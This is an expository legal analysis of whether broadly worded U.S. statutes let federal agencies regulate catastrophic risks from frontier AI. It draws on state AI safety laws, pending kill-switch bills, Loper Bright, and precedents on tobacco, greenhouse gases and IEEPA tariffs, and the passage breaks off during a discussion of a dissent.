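# Whether General Statutes Give Regulators Authority over Frontier AI Risks

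## How agencies get power from broadly worded laws

A U.S. federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute. The statute determines what the agency may regulate, which tools it may use and what penalties it may seek. If the agency goes further, a court can set its action aside, even if the danger it addresses is real. For example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices because Congress added those words to the Federal Trade Commission Act in 1938. It cannot regulate air traffic because no statute authorizes it to.

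No federal statute puts an agency in charge of catastrophic risks from frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Catastrophic risks are risks of very large harm, such as from mass-casualty weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI systems. An agency that wants to act on these risks has to find its power in a general statute, which gives power in broad words without naming the technology or hazard at issue. An explicit grant, by contrast, is statutory text that names the subject and gives an agency power over it.

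Agencies use their powers in four main ways. A rule binds a whole class of companies, and issuing one normally requires a published proposal, a period for public comment and a reasoned final text. An order binds a named company. In an investigation, the agency demands documents or testimony, often before it has proof that anyone broke the law. In a lawsuit, it asks a judge for a penalty or an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it). Few agencies hold all four powers over every subject they oversee. For example, an agency that can question a developer about its safety tests may be unable to forbid a release.

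An executive order can direct an agency to use authority it already has, but cannot supply authority that Congress withheld. This limit is at issue in a current dispute over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws. In July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a proposed policy statement, under which federal law would implicitly displace a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) observes that none of the federal actions so far is a statute. A policy statement does not bind courts, so the FTC's preemption theory can succeed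 only if the underlying statute supports it.

### Laws and bills that name frontier AI

The explicit grants that exist are state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models that a developer trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, contains a narrower definition of catastrophic risk than the general one. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things:

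- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a plan for managing such risks and follow it. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The statute does not let any official block a model's release or order its withdrawal, and a developer that writes a modest plan and follows it has arguably met most of the law's requirements.

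New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and uses the same thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk as California's law. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The Act also creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* notes that this office can write rules. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement resembles a license but works more like registration, because the Act requires the developer's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, not evidence that the model is safe. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, has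 similar requirements and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

Two bills in Congress would go further, because each would let a cabinet secretary stop a model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 23, 2026. As introduced, the bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for developers' risk plans. The under secretary would also license the private organizations that check the largest developers, but would not license models.

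The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the bill's emergency power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding, and the developer could contest it at a hearing and then in court. Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. The summary calls this power the "exclusive means by which any federal actor may restrict a frontier model" on such grounds. If Congress enacted that clause, no agency could use a general statute to halt a model for imminent catastrophic risk, even if the statute's wording clearly covered that risk.

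Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the second bill on the same day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002 and require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* puts the penalty for defying an order at up to $20 million a day. The two bills conflict as introduced, since one would give Homeland Security a power that the other would reserve to Commerce.

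Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The bill's July text would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that an outline Trahan released on November 19 would let more protective state laws stand, and that the new text is not yet public. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by December 1, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and Trahan may go ahead without him. Any bill Congress has not passed lapses when the current session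 ends in early January, and its sponsors would then have to start again in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

### How judges read the older statutes

Until Congress passes a law on frontier AI, federal power over it depends on how courts read laws that do not mention it. For forty years, agencies had an advantage in disputes over what a statute meant, because under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if the judge would have chosen another.

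The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Herring fishermen had challenged a federal rule that made them pay for the government-required observers on their boats, and the lower courts had sided with the agency under *Chevron*. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means and must find the best reading even when the statute is ambiguous.

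A court may still respect an agency's interpretation of a statute, especially if the agency adopted it around the time the law was enacted and has held it consistently since. Congress can also give an agency discretion, e.g. by letting it define a term or regulate as it finds "appropriate". The court then decides the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them.

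An agency that reads an old consumer or trade law to cover frontier models cannot show that it held this view when Congress wrote the law, because the models did not exist. But it may be able to show that it has read the law's general words consistently, and that those words have covered one new product after another. *Loper Bright* does not limit a broad statute to the things its drafters had in mind, and the best reading of general language may well be broad.

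Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. Broad words that could plausibly cover the power are not enough. The litigation over greenhouse gases and tariffs shows when courts apply the doctrine and how strictly they now do so.

### Three estimates of what existing law can do

The most expansive estimate comes from *Taking Further Agency Action on AI*, a 2024 report by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and Governing for Impact, a regulatory policy group. It makes more than 80 recommendations for the White House and for labor, education, housing and financial regulators, all under existing statutes. The report argues that most laws apply regardless of the technology used, so discrimination by a lender is still illegal when done through software. As Lina Khan,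 then chair of the FTC, put it, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." The report also suggests that agencies know little about their own powers over AI. When the White House budget office asked them to list those powers in 2020, only the Department of Health and Human Services appears to have answered in detail.

That case is strong for the harms the report mainly covers, such as those from automated lending and tenant screening, but weaker for catastrophic risk. The report appeared shortly before *Loper Bright* and anticipated the fall of *Chevron*, but it did not analyze how each recommendation would fare in court. The figure of 80 therefore counts what agencies could try. The Center for American Progress itself still considers new AI legislation necessary.

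*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, published the same year by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, examines whether the government could track and license advanced AI hardware and the creation and dissemination of frontier models without a new statute. Its short answer is "no", but it ranks existing authorities by likely usefulness. The more promising ones include the Defense Production Act (a Korean War law on industrial production), export controls, emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding and the FTC's consumer protection powers. The Atomic Energy Act, copyright law and the statutes on biological and chemical weapons rank lower.

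Most of these would supply only a piece of the scheme. The survey rates export controls, for instance, as a possible basis for licensing but does not list them as a way to track who is building what. It deliberately includes doubtful candidates, and it does not estimate whether any given use would survive a lawsuit, because too much would depend on the details. It treats existing powers as a stopgap while legislation is months or years away, and says the executive branch should not normally create a licensing program for a transformative technology without Congress.

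*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) takes the firmest position on the limits of existing law. It considers "approval regulation", under which a developer would need the government's permission before it trained a frontier model, released its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or sold access to it. Mark and Scher conclude that the major questions doctrine and other parts of administrative law will require Congress to pass a statute first. They base approval regulation on the agencies that certify aircraft, approve drugs and license nuclear reactors. Each of those agencies acts under legislation written for the purpose, which supports their conclusion. It is also more credible because they regard approval regulation as sound policy, and so have no reason to understate the power that agencies already hold. They allow that emergency powers might let the government restrict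 dangerous AI in a true emergency. They also doubt that a new statute would be enough, since ordinary rulemaking may be too slow to keep up with AI.

There is little dispute over licensing, since both legal analyses hold that a full regime requires an act of Congress and the Center for American Progress does not claim otherwise. It is less clear what agencies can do short of licensing. Mark and Scher's argument does not imply that an agency needs a new law to demand a developer's test results, punish a false claim about safety or restrict a particular export. The wording of each general statute matters most for measures like these, which might reduce a catastrophic risk without amounting to control over the whole industry.

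### What decides a particular case

Whether a general statute reaches a given risk depends on four questions.

A general statute gives an agency authority over an AI risk only if its words cover the conduct involved. A false statement about a model's safeguards is easy to describe as a deceptive practice. It is much less clear whether a model that people use over the internet is a "product", or whether running it for a foreign customer is an "export". Since *Loper Bright*, judges decide such questions without deferring to the agency.

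An agency's authority under a broadly worded law can depend on the remedy it seeks. The same wording may support a request for documents but not a ban. The more a remedy would reshape an industry, the more likely a court is to ask for clear authorization.

Courts give more respect to an agency's reading of a statute when the agency adopted it early and has held it consistently. They may doubt a claim of authority if the agency went decades without asserting it or said it lacked the power, as in the tobacco litigation.

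A later statute on the same subject can suggest that Congress thought the earlier one did not cover it, or can build on the agency's reading of the earlier statute and so confirm that reading. Bills that never passed are weaker evidence. A member of Congress may vote for a new emergency power over AI because the member believes no agency has one, or because the member believes an agency probably does and wants to remove doubt.

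## Tobacco: what courts make of a power long unused

For most of the twentieth century, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told Congress that it could not regulate ordinary cigarettes. In August 1996 it issued a rule regulating them. The lawsuit over that rule became the leading case on non-assertion, an agency's long failure to use a power it later claims, whether it had stayed silent about the power or denied having it.

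The FDA acted under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a general statute covering "drugs" and "devices". The Act's definitions of these terms do not mention tobacco. Any article other than food counts as a drug if its maker or seller intends it to affect the structure or function of the body. A device is an instrument, apparatus or similar article with the same kind of intended effect.

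The U.S. Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000) recounts how the FDA applied these words to cigarettes. The agency reasoned that nicotine affects the body by causing addiction, calming or stimulating the smoker and holding down weight, and that manufacturers intend those effects. A cigarette also has parts that deliver a controlled dose of nicotine, so the FDA treated it as a device carrying a drug.

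Intent was the hardest element to show, because cigarette companies did not advertise their products as drugs. The Department of Justice's 1999 brief, *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp*, sets out the evidence. Nicotine's effects were so well known that any reasonable manufacturer would foresee them, and as many as 92% of smokers were addicted. The companies' own papers were more damaging. In the 1960s, Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". The FDA also found that manufacturers of low-tar cigarettes used stronger tobacco blends and chemical additives to keep the nicotine dose up.

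The rule was modest and left adults free to buy cigarettes. It banned sales to people under 18, made shops check the photo identification of buyers under 27, and restricted vending machines and advertising that reached children. Tobacco companies, retailers and advertisers sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court struck the rule down by five votes to four. Ballotpedia's *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown and Williamson Tobacco Corporation* lists Justice Sandra Day O'Connor and the Court's four other more conservative members in the majority, and Justice Stephen Breyer among the dissenters.

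### Why the FDA lost

O'Connor's opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether nicotine met the definition of a drug. It assumed that a product could have an "intended" effect even if its seller made no medical claims. But it held that the rest of the Act, read with later tobacco laws, excluded tobacco from the FDA's authority.

The majority first reasoned that if the Act covered cigarettes, the FDA would have to ban them. The Act requires every drug or device on the market to be safe for its intended use, and the FDA had called cigarettes dangerous and attributed more than 400,000 American deaths a year to tobacco. A device that is dangerous when used as its label suggests is "misbranded", and no one may sell it. The FDA would also have had to place cigarettes in the strictest class of devices, which need approval before sale, and it could not have approved a product it had found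 unsafe. Yet Congress had passed six laws on tobacco and health since 1965, each on the assumption that cigarettes would stay on sale.

The FDA had tried to preempt this argument by saying that a ban would be dangerous. It warned that millions of addicted smokers would go into withdrawal, the health system might not cope, and a black market would sell worse cigarettes. The majority replied that the Act's test weighs a product's benefits for its users against its risks to them, and that whether a ban would do more harm than good is a separate question.

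The Department of Justice's fallback argument was better: if the Act did require a ban, Congress could change the Act. In the 1970s the FDA had concluded that the Act obliged it to ban the sweetener saccharin, and Congress suspended the ban. The saccharin case shows that an unwelcome result does not prove that a product lies outside a statute. But it is an imperfect precedent, because Congress had spent decades passing tobacco laws on the assumption that the Act did not cover tobacco, and had not done the same for saccharin.

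The majority also relied on the tobacco laws Congress passed during those decades. Congress required health warnings on cigarette packs in 1965 and barred agencies from requiring different ones. It banned broadcast advertising in 1969, and in the 1980s it revised the warnings and extended them to smokeless tobacco. In 1992 it tied some federal grants to state bans on sales to minors.

Throughout this period the FDA issued disclaimers, meaning statements that it lacked the power to regulate tobacco. Its predecessor had taken that position in 1914. FDA officials repeated it to Congress in 1965, 1972 and 1988, and the agency rejected petitions from an anti-smoking group in 1977 and 1980. It made an exception only for tobacco sold with medical claims, such as a brand of cigarettes sold as a slimming aid, which it acted against in the 1950s.

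The majority wrote that an agency may change its mind and that the Court's ruling did not rest on the FDA's reversal. The FDA's earlier disclaimers of authority mattered because Congress had heard them and then built a separate system of tobacco regulation on the understanding that they were correct. The majority held that Congress had thereby "ratified" the FDA's position.

One episode from the 1970s supports both sides. In 1975 a district court held that the Consumer Product Safety Commission could regulate cigarettes under a law on hazardous substances, and Congress removed that power the next year. The majority took this as a sign that Congress wanted no agency to make tobacco policy. The Department of Justice pointed out that Congress knew how to exempt tobacco, having done so in five other statutes, but had never exempted it from the definitions of drugs and devices. Both inferences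 are reasonable, so it is hard to accept the majority's view that Congress's intent was "unmistakable".

The majority also doubted that Congress would delegate a decision of such "economic and political significance" in "so cryptic a fashion", a remark that later helped give rise to the major questions doctrine. The majority stressed tobacco's "unique political history". LSU Law's *Supreme Court rules that the FDA has no authority to regulate tobacco* notes that tobacco was legal tender in some American colonies. Few other products have a comparable past, which limits how far the ruling extends.

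### The case for the FDA

Breyer argued for the four dissenters that the Act's words covered cigarettes and that its purpose, protecting public health, supported this reading. According to a news report in a medical journal, *Supreme Court rules that FDA cannot regulate tobacco industry*, he wrote that tobacco, "far more than most" products, carried the life-threatening risks that regulation exists to address. He found the later tobacco laws ambivalent. He also read the FDA's disclaimers as conditional, since in his view the agency had denied its power largely because it did not think it could prove the manufacturers' intent.

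On that reading, new evidence justified the change. The Department of Justice noted that no major health organization had classed nicotine as addictive before 1980, and that by 1994 every leading one had. Studies since 1980 had shown that most smokers smoked to satisfy an addiction. The companies' internal papers, almost none of which were public in 1980, had also become available.

The majority answered that the FDA's denials had been essentially unconditional, but the record is more mixed. When the FDA defended its 1977 refusal in court, it left open the possibility that "other evidence" might prove intent. But in 1972 its commissioner had testified that only Congress could take the step of labeling or banning cigarettes, an objection that no new study of nicotine could overcome. An agency that may want to regulate later is therefore better off saying that it lacks evidence than that it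 lacks authority.

The government would have a harder case today. It relied heavily on *Chevron*, which *Loper Bright* has since overruled. The FDA's consistent position from 1914 to 1995 would now count directly against its new one, even if Congress had never passed a tobacco law.

### Two older rulings on unused power

Long before the tobacco case, two disputes over the powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had produced what look like opposite rules.

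The earlier dispute involved Bunte Brothers, an Illinois candy manufacturer that sold "break and take" packages, in which the amount a buyer received depended on chance. The FTC considered this an unfair method of competition and had ordered some 120 competitors to stop selling such packages across state lines. Bunte Brothers went on selling them inside Illinois, where its out-of-state rivals could not, and the FTC ordered it to stop as well. At the time, the FTC's statute covered unfair methods of competition "in commerce", which meant interstate commerce. The FTC argued that this included local sales that hurt interstate competitors.

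The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Federal Trade Commission v. Bunte Brothers, Inc.* (1941), mainly because the statute's words did not naturally describe sales within one state. The Court also noted that the FTC had not claimed this power in 25 years. It held that "want of assertion" by officials who would presumably be alert to use a power is significant evidence about whether Congress granted it. This evidence was stronger because another agency had long controlled local railroad rates that harmed interstate traffic, so the FTC had a model for its argument throughout. The FTC had also asked Congress in 1935 for power over transactions "affecting" commerce, but Congress did not add that wording until 1975.

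Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting with two colleagues, pointed out that the FTC had not been entirely silent, since it had argued for control over some local activities in a 1921 case. He wrote that even complete silence would not have mattered, because agencies put off using their powers for many practical reasons and "mere nonuse" does not diminish a power that Congress has granted.

Nine years later a majority of the Court adopted much the same view in a case about salt producers. A court of appeals had upheld an FTC order telling the producers to stop certain pricing and marketing practices, and they had filed the reports the court required. About four years after that, in 1947, the FTC demanded new and much more detailed reports to check that they were still complying. Morton Salt and International Salt refused, arguing in part that the FTC had never used its reporting power in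 this way.

In *United States v. Morton Salt Co* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the FTC's demand for reports. The statute let the FTC require "special reports" on a corporation's business conduct and practices, and the Court found those words broad enough to cover the demand. It said that long disuse may justify "close scrutiny" of whether a power exists, but that an agency does not lose a granted power by letting it "lie dormant". It observed that agencies leave even unquestioned powers unused because they lack money, find it expedient or have more urgent work.

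The two rulings are compatible. Disuse can be evidence that Congress never granted a power, but it cannot take away a power that Congress did grant. *Bunte Brothers* itself says that granted authority "cannot evaporate" through lack of use. The cases came out differently mostly because of the statutory text. In the candy case, the words "in commerce" already counted against the FTC, and its past failure to claim the power confirmed the natural reading. In the salt case, the statute's words covered the FTC's demand, and the companies lost even though they could cite some helpful statements by the FTC and its officials.

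The consequences also differed. A win over Bunte Brothers would have given the FTC control over countless local businesses, and the Court wanted a "clearer mandate" before allowing that. In the salt case the FTC was only asking for information.

### How much each kind of history proves

An agency's silence about a hazard that did not yet exist is almost no evidence that the agency lacks authority over it. The government made a similar argument about tobacco, saying that although Congress did not discuss cigarettes when it passed the 1938 Act, the public then had no evidence that manufacturers intended nicotine's effects.

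An agency's failure to use a power is better evidence that it lacks the power if it knew about the hazard, especially if it also had a reason to act and the means to do so. The evidence is weaker if the agency was short of money or had more pressing work, and stronger if the problem was old and officials had repeatedly left the power unused. Challengers later raised this last objection against tariffs imposed under an emergency law that no president had previously used for that purpose.

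A disclaimer of authority usually weakens an agency's later claim more than silence does, because it shows that the agency considered the question and decided it had no authority. But a disclaimer alone need not defeat the claim. The tobacco disclaimers became decisive because Congress relied on them when it legislated. Where Congress has passed no such law, an agency has more room to explain why it changed its view, as the FTC later had to do with its earlier statements on data security.

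A failed request to Congress suggests that an agency doubted its own power. The majority in *Bunte Brothers* counted the FTC's 1935 request against the agency, while Douglas thought the request showed only that doubts existed. His caution is sensible, because an agency may ask for clearer statutory language to avoid years of litigation over a power it believes it has.

An agency's silence on frontier AI is so far weak evidence that it lacks authority, because the hazard is only a few years old. But an agency can disclaim authority over even a new hazard in one hearing. Suppose officials told Congress that they had no authority over dangerous models, and Congress then passed a law that only required developers to publish safety plans. A developer could argue, as the tobacco companies did, that Congress had relied on the testimony and had chosen disclosure over control. Officials would run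 less risk if they asked for clearer powers while maintaining that existing laws still applied.

### Why courts distrust failed bills

Members of Congress introduced bills to bring tobacco under the food and drug laws in 1929, 1963, 1965, 1987 and 1989, but none passed. The tobacco companies' supporters could argue that Congress had repeatedly considered and rejected the idea.

The Department of Justice gave the standard reasons for caution about inferring what Congress wanted from failed bills. Under the Constitution, Congress makes law by enacting bills, so a failed bill does not change the law. A bill can also fail for several reasons, including that members thought existing law was already sufficient. In the tobacco case, the same kind of inference could easily favor the FDA, because bills to exclude tobacco from the Act failed in 1995 and Congress did not overturn the FDA's rule in the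 three years after the agency issued it.

The U.S. Supreme Court said that it did not rely on the failed bills, but this is hard to accept entirely, because the opinion describes them at length and later cites Congress's rejection of them as a reason not to defer to the FDA. The bills were more useful as evidence of what Congress knew. In 1964, for example, the cabinet secretary responsible for the FDA urged Congress not to bring smoking products under the Act, warning that this might outlaw cigarettes. The following year, Congress chose warning labels instead. The secretary's testimony and the labeling law are much better evidence of Congress's thinking than the bill's failure.

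### The nine-year gap

After the ruling, the FDA could regulate cigarettes only if Congress passed a new law, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products* explains (Redhead and Feder 2004). Lawmakers had already drafted one in the late 1990s to carry out a proposed national settlement with the tobacco industry. In 2004 the Senate attached such a measure to a tax bill, but that October the negotiators reconciling the House and Senate versions rejected it (Redhead and Feder 2004).

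Congress explicitly gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009, through the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson* dates the Act to nine years after the decision. The Act put tobacco products in their own category, with standards based on public health, and did not let the FDA ban cigarettes outright. The FDA therefore no longer had to call cigarettes "safe" to regulate them.

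The delay probably led to more early deaths, although no one can say how many. The Department of Justice cited FDA findings that about a million children started smoking each year and that one in three young people who became regular smokers would die early as a result. At that rate, nine million children would have started during the delay. If the 1996 rule had stopped one in twenty of them, 450,000 fewer would have started. If all of those children would otherwise have become regular smokers, the rule would have prevented about 150,000 early deaths. The actual figure could be well below that, because every state already banned sales to minors and youth smoking fell in those years without the rule.

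## Greenhouse gases and tariffs: when courts require a clear grant

Seven years after the tobacco ruling, the Supreme Court again had to decide whether an old statute covered a new hazard, but this time the agency denied that it had authority. Massachusetts and other states wanted the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that, in the agency's judgment, contributes to pollution endangering public health or welfare. The provision does not name greenhouse gases, and the EPA said the provision did not cover them.

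In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Court held that greenhouse gases fit the Clean Air Act's definition of "air pollutant", which covers any substance that enters the air. The EPA had relied on the tobacco case, but the Court found the two cases different. The FDA would have had to ban cigarettes if it had authority over tobacco, while the EPA would only have to add one more standard to those it already set for cars. The EPA had never disclaimed power over greenhouse gases before this dispute, and in 1998 it had said that it had such power. Congress had not created a separate set of laws on the assumption that the EPA lacked that power.

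In 2009 the EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" became the legal basis for the agency's limits on emissions from cars and trucks.

### From cars to power plants

The EPA concluded that once it regulated greenhouse gases from cars, permit requirements in other parts of the Act applied to those gases too. A company needs one permit to build a facility that could emit 250 tons a year of "any air pollutant", or 100 tons for some types of facility, and another to operate a facility that could emit 100 tons. Those thresholds suit pollutants such as sulfur dioxide, but even an ordinary large building can emit far more carbon dioxide than that. The EPA estimated that applications for construction permits would rise from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000, and that the number of facilities needing operating permits would rise from fewer than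 15,000 to about 6.1 million.

The EPA admitted that this would make the permit programs unrecognizable to the Congress that wrote them, so it decided to start with facilities that could emit at least 100,000 tons a year and consider smaller ones later.

In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2014), the Supreme Court rejected the plan. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the broad definition in *Massachusetts* describes what the EPA may consider regulating but does not require it to regulate every such substance under every program. The EPA had read "any air pollutant" more narrowly in the permit rules for decades, since nobody thought Congress wanted to require permits for large emitters of steam. The Court also held that the agency could not replace the statute's numerical thresholds with its own. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Supreme Court Trims Back EPA Efforts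 to 'Tailor' Greenhouse Gas Permitting*, a law firm's analysis, highlights another passage, in which the Court was skeptical of agencies that discover an "unheralded power" over much of the economy in an old law.

The EPA nevertheless got most of what it wanted. The Court let it require greenhouse gas controls at facilities that already needed permits for other pollutants. The government's lawyer had told the Court that those facilities produced about 83% of greenhouse gas emissions from stationary sources in the United States. The Court rejected the reading that would have extended the EPA's authority to additional facilities, but those produced only 3%.

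The next climate case concerned power plants. Section 111 of the Clean Air Act lets the EPA set emission limits based on the "best system of emission reduction" that it finds adequately demonstrated. The agency had used this power for existing plants only a handful of times since 1970, each time choosing measures that made a plant run more cleanly, such as filters and scrubbers.

*West Virginia v. EPA* describes the EPA's Clean Power Plan of 2015 as having three parts. Coal plants would burn fuel more efficiently, electricity production would shift from coal to natural gas, and production would also shift from both fuels to wind and solar power. Most of the emissions reductions would come from the two shifts. The EPA set limits so strict that no existing coal plant could meet them without cutting its output, paying for cleaner generation elsewhere or buying emission credits. It projected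 that coal would supply 27% of the country's electricity by 2030, down from 38% in 2014.

The plan never took effect, because the Court suspended it in 2016 and the EPA repealed it in 2019. In 2022 the Court still ruled, by six votes to three, that the plan had exceeded the EPA's authority. It held that a program that restructured the power industry needed clear authorization from Congress. The Court acknowledged that shifting generation could count as a "system", but it found the phrase "best system" too vague to supply that authorization, because almost anything could count as one. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2022) summarizes the Court's other reasons: the EPA had no special expertise in deciding how the country should generate its electricity, Congress had repeatedly declined to enact similar programs, and the agency had found its new power in a little-used provision of the Act.

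Justice Elena Kagan noted in dissent that by the time of the ruling, the power industry had already cut its emissions by more than the plan required. This weakens the claim that the plan would have transformed the economy. But the majority was also concerned about the power the EPA claimed, because an agency that could order some shift away from coal could also order a much larger one.

After the decision, the EPA could still regulate power plants by other means. Before the ruling, the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program had considered whether the Court might end the EPA's authority over greenhouse gases. It later noted that the opinion did not go as far as some had feared.

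The EPA has since tried to give up much of that authority. In February 2026 it repealed the endangerment finding and the greenhouse gas standards for vehicles that depended on it. Citing the major questions doctrine, the agency now says the Act's vehicle provision does not cover global climate change. Health and environmental groups have challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington. They have a strong precedent in *Massachusetts*. In 2014 the Supreme Court described that decision as holding that the Act authorizes greenhouse gas standards for vehicles if the EPA judges that the emissions contribute to climate change.

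If the courts agree with the EPA that the statute does not reach climate change, no future EPA can use it for that purpose without a new law. If the EPA had only reweighed the scientific evidence, a later administration could weigh it differently again. An agency that relies on general statutory language to regulate AI would face the same risk, because its later leaders could disclaim the power and ask a court to make that change permanent.

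### The tariff case

Three rulings on pandemic measures added to the major questions doctrine, and the Court discussed all three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). In 2021 the Court blocked a nationwide halt to evictions and added agency expertise as a factor, because a public health agency was regulating landlords and tenants. In January 2022 it blocked a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people and added long disuse as a factor, because the workplace safety agency had never issued such a broad health rule in half a century. In 2023 it rejected the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt and added that the doctrine also applies to statutes written for emergencies.

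Courts do uphold some large measures. On the day it blocked the workplace rule, the Court upheld a vaccine requirement for millions of health care workers. The statute let the health department set safety requirements for health care facilities and did not mention vaccines. But the department already regulated safety in those facilities, and state laws commonly required their workers to be vaccinated.

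The tariff case tested whether the same limits apply to a president. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad after declaring a national emergency. The president may then, among other things, investigate, block, regulate or prohibit imports and other transactions in foreign-owned property. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under the Act. They included a tariff of at least 10% on imports from every trading partner, and the total rate on most Chinese goods at one point reached 145%. Importers paid more than $200 billion in total, according to law professor Ronald Levin's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* in The Regulatory Review.

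Small businesses and a group of states sued. On February 20, 2026, the Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the main opinion, and all six justices in the majority agreed with its reading of the statute. The Act gives the president power to "regulate" imports but does not mention tariffs or duties. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for instance, may regulate the trading of securities but cannot tax it. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution bars Congress from taxing, so the government's reading would have made part of the Act unconstitutional.

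The same six Supreme Court justices called the fact that no president had ever found such a power in IEEPA "strong evidence that it does not exist", and cited *Bunte Brothers*, the 1941 candy case. The argument from disuse therefore has the support of a majority, including the three justices who reject the major questions doctrine.

Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that applied the major questions doctrine. That part is a plurality opinion, which gives the reasoning of some justices on the winning side but not of a majority of the Court. The distinction is easy to miss. King, Farah and Clark (2026), in *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*, first reported that the Court had struck down the tariffs on major questions grounds, and their outlet later issued a correction.

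The plurality relied on three main points:

- **History.** No president had used IEEPA for tariffs in its half century of existence. Presidents had used the Act regularly for other purposes, and had imposed tariffs under other laws.
- **Congress's practice.** When Congress lets a president set tariffs, it uses words such as "duty" and adds limits. One law caps the rate at 15% and the duration at 150 days. Under the government's reading of IEEPA, a president could avoid all such limits by declaring an emergency.
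- **Size.** The government's own figures included a $4 trillion reduction in the national deficit and trade agreements worth up to $15 trillion. The student debt case had involved $430 billion.

Roberts also refused to make an exception for emergencies. He observed that dozens of emergencies declared under IEEPA are still in force, including the first, which dates from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago. If declaring an emergency could give presidents vast powers, they would have a reason to declare emergencies and prolong them.

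Roberts's refusal to make an exception for foreign affairs was narrower. The government conceded that a president has no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime, and the plurality reasoned that Congress would not use vague language to give away a power that belongs to it alone. Roberts left open how the doctrine applies to foreign affairs powers that the Constitution divides between Congress and the president.

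### Four ways to read the same statute

Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, saw no need for a special doctrine. IEEPA lists nine verbs and eleven kinds of transaction, which combine into 99 possible actions. It would be strange, she reasoned, if "regulate importation" raised revenue when none of the other 98 does. She also considered how Congress normally delegates power over tariffs and how earlier presidents had read the Act.

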